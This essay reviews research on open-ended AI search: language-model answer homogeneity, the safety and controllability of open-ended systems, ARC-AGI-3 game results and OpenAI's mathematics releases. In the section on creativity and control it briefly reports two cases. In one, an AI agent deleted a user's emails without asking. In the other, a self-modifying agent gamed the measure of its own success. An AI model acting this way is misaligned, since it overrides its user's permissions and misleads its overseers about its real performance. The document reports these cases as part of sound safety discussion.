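A language model that always makes similar suggestions would be a poor source of variation. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) claims that language models give remarkably similar answers to open-ended questions, and presents this as a long-term threat to human creativity. In its best-known example, answers to the request "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into two clusters. It concludes that developers need to change how they train the models, because changing how people use them is not enough.

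Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute all three results. They sorted the metaphors by what each one compares time to, such as a thief or a river, and did not find two clusters. They also object to the baseline, which was the similarity between answers to unrelated questions. Two people describing their breakfasts will sound more alike than one describing breakfast and another describing a funeral, however original they are. Answering the same question accounted for much of the measured similarity, but not all of it. Different prompts also reliably made the answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real.

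Their objections are reasonable, but the models in the Picbreeder replication also repeated themselves, and SPADE's designer did the same when it had no documents to draw on.

An archive can help by rejecting near-copies, as QD-Rec does, and by giving the model different starting points, so that even a predictable change produces something new. When Faldor and colleagues removed the archive from OMNI-EPIC, the range of tasks narrowed. An archive's usefulness also depends on how it measures difference. AlphaEvolve's archive can keep programs of different lengths, but a long program and a short one may contain the same idea.

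Earlier artefacts can also hold a model back. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, a survey by Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), cites several studies which found that models given relevant papers stuck closely to them, and that better retrieval often made the output less diverse. Goldie and colleagues mention earlier work in which agents that started with a complete program only adjusted its settings. An archive could have the same effect, because it shows the model old work at every step.

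Variety from other sources might therefore be necessary. Georgiev and colleagues found that a run using only the best models sometimes did worse than one that occasionally used cheaper ones, perhaps because the cheaper models suggested different approaches. In the Picbreeder replication, personas added both variety and noise.

In their survey, Shahhosseini and colleagues borrow three categories from the philosopher Margaret Boden: combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing way of thinking, and changing that way of thinking. They find that current methods mostly do the first two. This is consistent with the work of Georgiev and colleagues in mathematics, where AlphaEvolve was best at combining standard ideas. An archive makes it easier to accumulate such combinations, and a long series of them might eventually produce a new kind of idea, but the searches so far have been too short and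 too closely tied to their scores to show this.

### Creativity and control

Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman argue in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that the features that make open-ended search inventive also make it hard to control. They distinguish three things that can come apart:

- what the designer hopes to get
- what the search actually rewards
- what the resulting agents pursue

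In ordinary optimisation, the designer usually tries to describe the desired result directly in the reward. An open-ended search rewards something indirect, such as novelty or survival, in the hope that useful things will appear along the way. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, but it also produced people who enjoy sugar and use birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules without choosing the products.

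Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that passing a safety check is weak evidence of what an open-ended system will produce next year, because under Hughes and colleagues' definition such a system must keep producing surprises. A search for new cleaning products might pass every test for months, then produce one that gives off a poisonous gas.

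This inference is weaker than it looks. The definition also requires learnability, which is a reason to monitor such a system continuously rather than approve it once. And an artefact can be hard to predict but harmless, like the coin-tossing program, which meets the definition. Sheth and colleagues partly allow for this by measuring harm separately from surprise.

They also argue that a system can't maximise speed, novelty and safety all at once. That is plausible for drugs or robots, where tests are slow and failures do damage. It applies less to mathematics, where a proof checker can quickly reject an invalid proof, however strange it is.

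Their real-life examples do not come from open-ended search. In one, an AI agent doing an ordinary task began deleting its user's emails after its faulty memory lost an instruction to ask first. AlphaEvolve's impossible scores likewise came from optimising a fixed measure, and researchers have reported a self-modifying agent that gamed the measure of its own success. A system with a fixed goal can still be unpredictable if it can find unexpected ways to score well. Systems that combine inventive search with a fixed score could have the problems of both.

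As a precaution, Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents in isolated environments with time limits, and the archive recorded which agent had made each change. They found no sign of harmful behaviour. The system could edit only its own code, and only to do better on programming tasks, so this is little evidence that a search with more freedom would be safe.

One reply to the safety objection is that people have long steered open-ended processes without being able to predict them. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that people bred wolves into dogs, and that foxes became tame within 30 generations of selective breeding. But they also mention the cane toads released in Australia to control a pest. The toads did great ecological damage and left the pest unaffected. Breeders can inspect each generation before letting it reproduce, a control that people lost when they released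 the toads.

Another reply is that open-ended search can make other systems safer by finding their weaknesses, as MADRID did with simulated football teams. Sheth and colleagues agree that this is an important benefit, but say the same search could produce new failures once it goes beyond what anyone has tested.

Experiments could settle part of the disagreement. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest copying a search partway through and continuing the copies separately to see how much their results diverge. They also propose using novelty search to find as many ways as possible to move through a maze without ever trying one that hits a wall. A search that could learn to recognise crashes only by crashing would fail this test and would be unsuitable for tasks where a single failure is unacceptable.

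## How conventionally trained systems handle new problems

Open-ended search may be unnecessary for robustness if larger networks, broader data and ordinary reinforcement learning can produce it. Lehman and colleagues considered this objection in January 2025. They accepted that scaling had been extremely powerful and that the failures of current models kept changing, but doubted that any amount of data would teach a network to deal with unknown unknowns. As evidence, they cited tasks that AI systems couldn't yet do reliably, such as solving unfamiliar puzzles and driving in a foreign country. General-purpose models have improved a great deal since then, so these tasks can provide a rough test of the argument.

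### Why broad data might be enough

Lehman and colleagues attribute the success of language models to the breadth of their training. A request for a wedding speech in the style of a weather forecast may be new, but a model that has read thousands of speeches and thousands of forecasts can produce something in between. They think much language-based behaviour works this way, and that many everyday tasks never require handling unknown unknowns.

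They also accept that models that reason step by step may cope better with surprises, because people use reasoning for this. But they don't think reasoning is enough. A driver can reason carefully about every hazard she knows without asking whether her list is complete. And if a model learned how to reason from examples, its reasoning might fail in a situation unlike any of them.

### Games without instructions

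In 2019 the researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the same rule, such as filling each enclosed area with yellow, turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet suspected that machine-learning models struggle to acquire skills that their training data hardly covers, so he gave each puzzle its own rule.

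Lehman and colleagues called a task of this kind "effectively an unknown unknown" for the model. Their example was already becoming outdated, because OpenAI's o3 model had achieved a high score in December 2024. They wrote that the puzzles had defeated language models "until recently".

ARC Prize, the foundation that now maintains the puzzles, released its third benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It uses turn-based games instead of puzzles and gives no instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. People can solve all the games, and about 500 members of the public took part in the tests that set the human baseline.

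When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model scored 0.50%, according to ARC Prize's later rescoring. Six months after the release, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions on games that ARC Prize does not publish, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The result depends heavily on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a game. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company, Astra keeps only the notes it writes for itself. A second harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The table shows Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort.

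| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with the memory features than at the highest setting without them. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but Sol solved all six once it could keep its reasoning. Part of the models' apparent inability to handle unfamiliar games was therefore due to a shortage of memory, so the early low scores are weaker evidence for Lehman and colleagues' argument.

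Memory features don't account for all the progress, though. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news reports, including the site's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra still scores 62.7%.

Astra also needed little experience of each game. With the memory features and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more trial and error than people even after they learned to win.

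Its notes suggest that Astra managed this by inventing a compact shorthand for each game to record where objects were, which rules they followed and which moves to make next. In a separate test where it could write and run code, it wrote a program to navigate the maze, added rules for combat, modelled the patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. This resembles Lange and Kording's account, in which people deal with novelty by building a causal model on the spot. Astra did this as a single agent, without selection among a population of varied agents.

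### Whether an announced test can contain unknown unknowns

Suppose a school announces in March that its September exam will consist of card games nobody has seen before. The pupils can't learn the rules in advance, but they can spend six months practising how to learn card games. A high mark would then show that a pupil is good at picking up new card games, but it would show little about how she would handle an unexpected problem of a different kind, such as a fire during the exam.

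ARC-AGI-3 resembles this exam. Its test games are secret, but their format is public and anyone can play the sample games. A company could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them. The March 2026 scores may therefore be a fairer measure of how systems handle an unexpected kind of task than the September scores, because developers had had less time to prepare.

The games are also easier to explore than the real world. ARC Prize notes that their mechanics are deterministic and their goals closed-ended, so an action that worked once will work again in the same circumstances. A player can also safely press a button to find out what it does, whereas a forager who tries a strange mushroom could be poisoned.

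ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and says the games don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. But the ability to discover rules and goals should be useful in many settings besides games. Lehman and colleagues chose this type of task as an example of what conventional methods leave out, so it would be unfair to accept failure on it as evidence of a blind spot but dismiss success as irrelevant. The record since January 2025 counts against their broader doubts about unfamiliar tasks, although it doesn't show how models handle events that no test-maker has thought of.

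### Driving abroad and failing together

Lehman and colleagues' other example, sending a self-driving car from America to Britain with no further training, is harder to check, because a company has no reason to try this when it could collect local data first. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in American cities, announced in October 2025 that it would bring its service to London, and planned to start with trained specialists behind the wheel. Success after such preparation would show that a system can adapt to a new country, but not how well it would have driven there without further training.

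Left-hand traffic was never an unknown unknown either. Video and text from all over the world may include many examples of British roads, so a system trained on them can have Britain in its training distribution before it ever drives there. Local oddities that nobody recorded are harder to handle.

Lehman and colleagues also warned that a fleet running a single policy could fail all at once. In December 2025 a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and a number of Waymo's cars stopped in the streets. Waymo said its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. During the power cut, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up.

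The engineers had anticipated a dark traffic light. The trouble came from hundreds of lights going dark at once and a cautious policy shared by the whole fleet. There would probably have been fewer requests if some cars had followed a different policy, but engineers could also fix the problem by changing the shared one, as in anticipate-and-train. The incident supports the warning about shared weaknesses, but it doesn't show that an open-ended search would have produced a better driver.

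### Sixty-eight open problems

Open problems in mathematics are new in a different way, because no published solution exists for a model to memorise. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, built a test from such problems and introduced it in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The problems come from the many hundreds that Paul Erdős posed, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 still open in August 2026, favouring the most interesting and difficult (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

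A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It has no internet access but can use an offline library of mathematical papers. In the main run, each of five models had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none.

Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, which brought its total to five problems, at a cost of more than $220,000. One of the five, the first problem in Bloom's catalogue, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In this example it is 8, which is half of 2⁴. Astra disproved the conjecture in two of its four attempts.

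Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and two others in one attempt out of three, but all 172 attempts on the remaining problems failed. The test may underestimate how often the model finds a valid argument, because writing a proof in Lean can take a huge amount of work. An earlier AI-generated result took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

The number of solved problems has risen quickly since then. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a large release of results from OpenAI.

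### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that it described in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* as new results from an unreleased frontier model. They cover 372 groups of related results, and OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group answered one problem, the model would have succeeded on about 9% of the problems.

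The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and an answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s. When OpenAI published the manuscripts, mathematicians had not confirmed these results, and the independent advisory group it consulted about the release had not endorsed them.

How much anyone has checked varies from one manuscript to another:

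- About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).
- OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces this to a sign error that ruined an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.
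- OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, assumptions and citations, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs without a Lean version will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

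SiliconANGLE (2026), writing about an earlier set of ten OpenAI results, points out that even with a Lean proof, a mathematician has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. A valid proof may also not be new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found solutions that other people had already published.

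General-purpose models now seem to produce a substantial amount of new mathematics, though nobody yet knows exactly how much of this release will survive scrutiny. This matters for the claim about invention because Georgiev and colleagues had judged that AlphaEvolve, which evolves programs in an archive, was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a new insight. If specialists find new insights in these proofs, a general-purpose model will have done something AlphaEvolve seemed unable to do.

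The results are weaker evidence about robustness. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* explains that mathematics suits this kind of training because it has precise rules and answers that are right or wrong. The rules of logic are also the same in solved and unsolved problems, and a failed proof harms nobody. A model that is very good at finding proofs can still drive badly in an unusual situation, such as passing a trailer full of traffic lights.

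### What nobody outside the companies can tell

Calling these models conventionally trained is partly an assumption. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the product of years of research in pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data), reinforcement learning and alignment. That description leaves out where the training tasks came from. People may have written them, or a program may have invented them and adjusted their difficulty, as SPADE does. It is therefore unclear whether open-ended search contributed to the successes of 2026.

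*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most of the mathematical model's results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Working from a single prompt would leave no role for an archive that grows over many rounds, though the model may well have tried and dropped many approaches within a single run. OpenAI has not published the prompts.

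It's also unclear who chose the questions. Several mathematicians found some of them so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model might be posing its own problems. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked. If the model did pose some of the questions, it was inventing problems as well as solving them, as POET does. Otherwise, the release is an example of very good problem-solving.

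Secrecy also makes it hard to judge how new a result was to the model. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. Outsiders can't settle such a dispute without knowing what data the model had been given.

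### Researchers as the open-ended search

Some of these models' success may come from an open-ended search by researchers, who keep inventing new tasks, collecting new data and finding new weaknesses. Lehman and colleagues compare POET to the way the machine-learning community sets itself new benchmarks. They also describe how researchers find a flaw in a learning algorithm, patch it, and then find the next one.

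For its ARC series, ARC Prize looks for tasks that people can solve and current models can't, much as POET keeps courses that are neither impossible nor too easy. When models master one set, ARC Prize designs another, a process it describes as a feedback loop between research questions and advances in AI. Results can also become stepping stones. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* mentions that an AI-generated disproof from May 2026 has already inspired further work.

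If this account is right, conventional training works partly because it sits within a larger open-ended process carried out by people. That would support the importance of open-endedness but weaken the case for automating it, since people already do it. The account would also be a poor defence of the original argument if all human involvement counted as open-ended search. People were involved in every successful AI system, so no success of conventional training could then count against the argument.

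The comparison also fails when a system faces an unexpected situation. Researchers usually respond after a failure, which improves the next model but doesn't help a passenger in a car running the current one. Lehman and colleagues want agents that can cope the first time. Patching models every few months doesn't produce such agents unless the patches add up to a more general ability, as Astra's skill at unfamiliar games suggests they sometimes do.

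Speed is a better reason to automate the search for new challenges. The games in ARC-AGI-3 went from almost unsolved to almost completely solved in six months, at least for a model with its own memory features. If people need longer than that to design the next challenge, their search will start to slow the training and testing of new models. ARC Prize is now considering how its next benchmarks could measure open-ended innovation.
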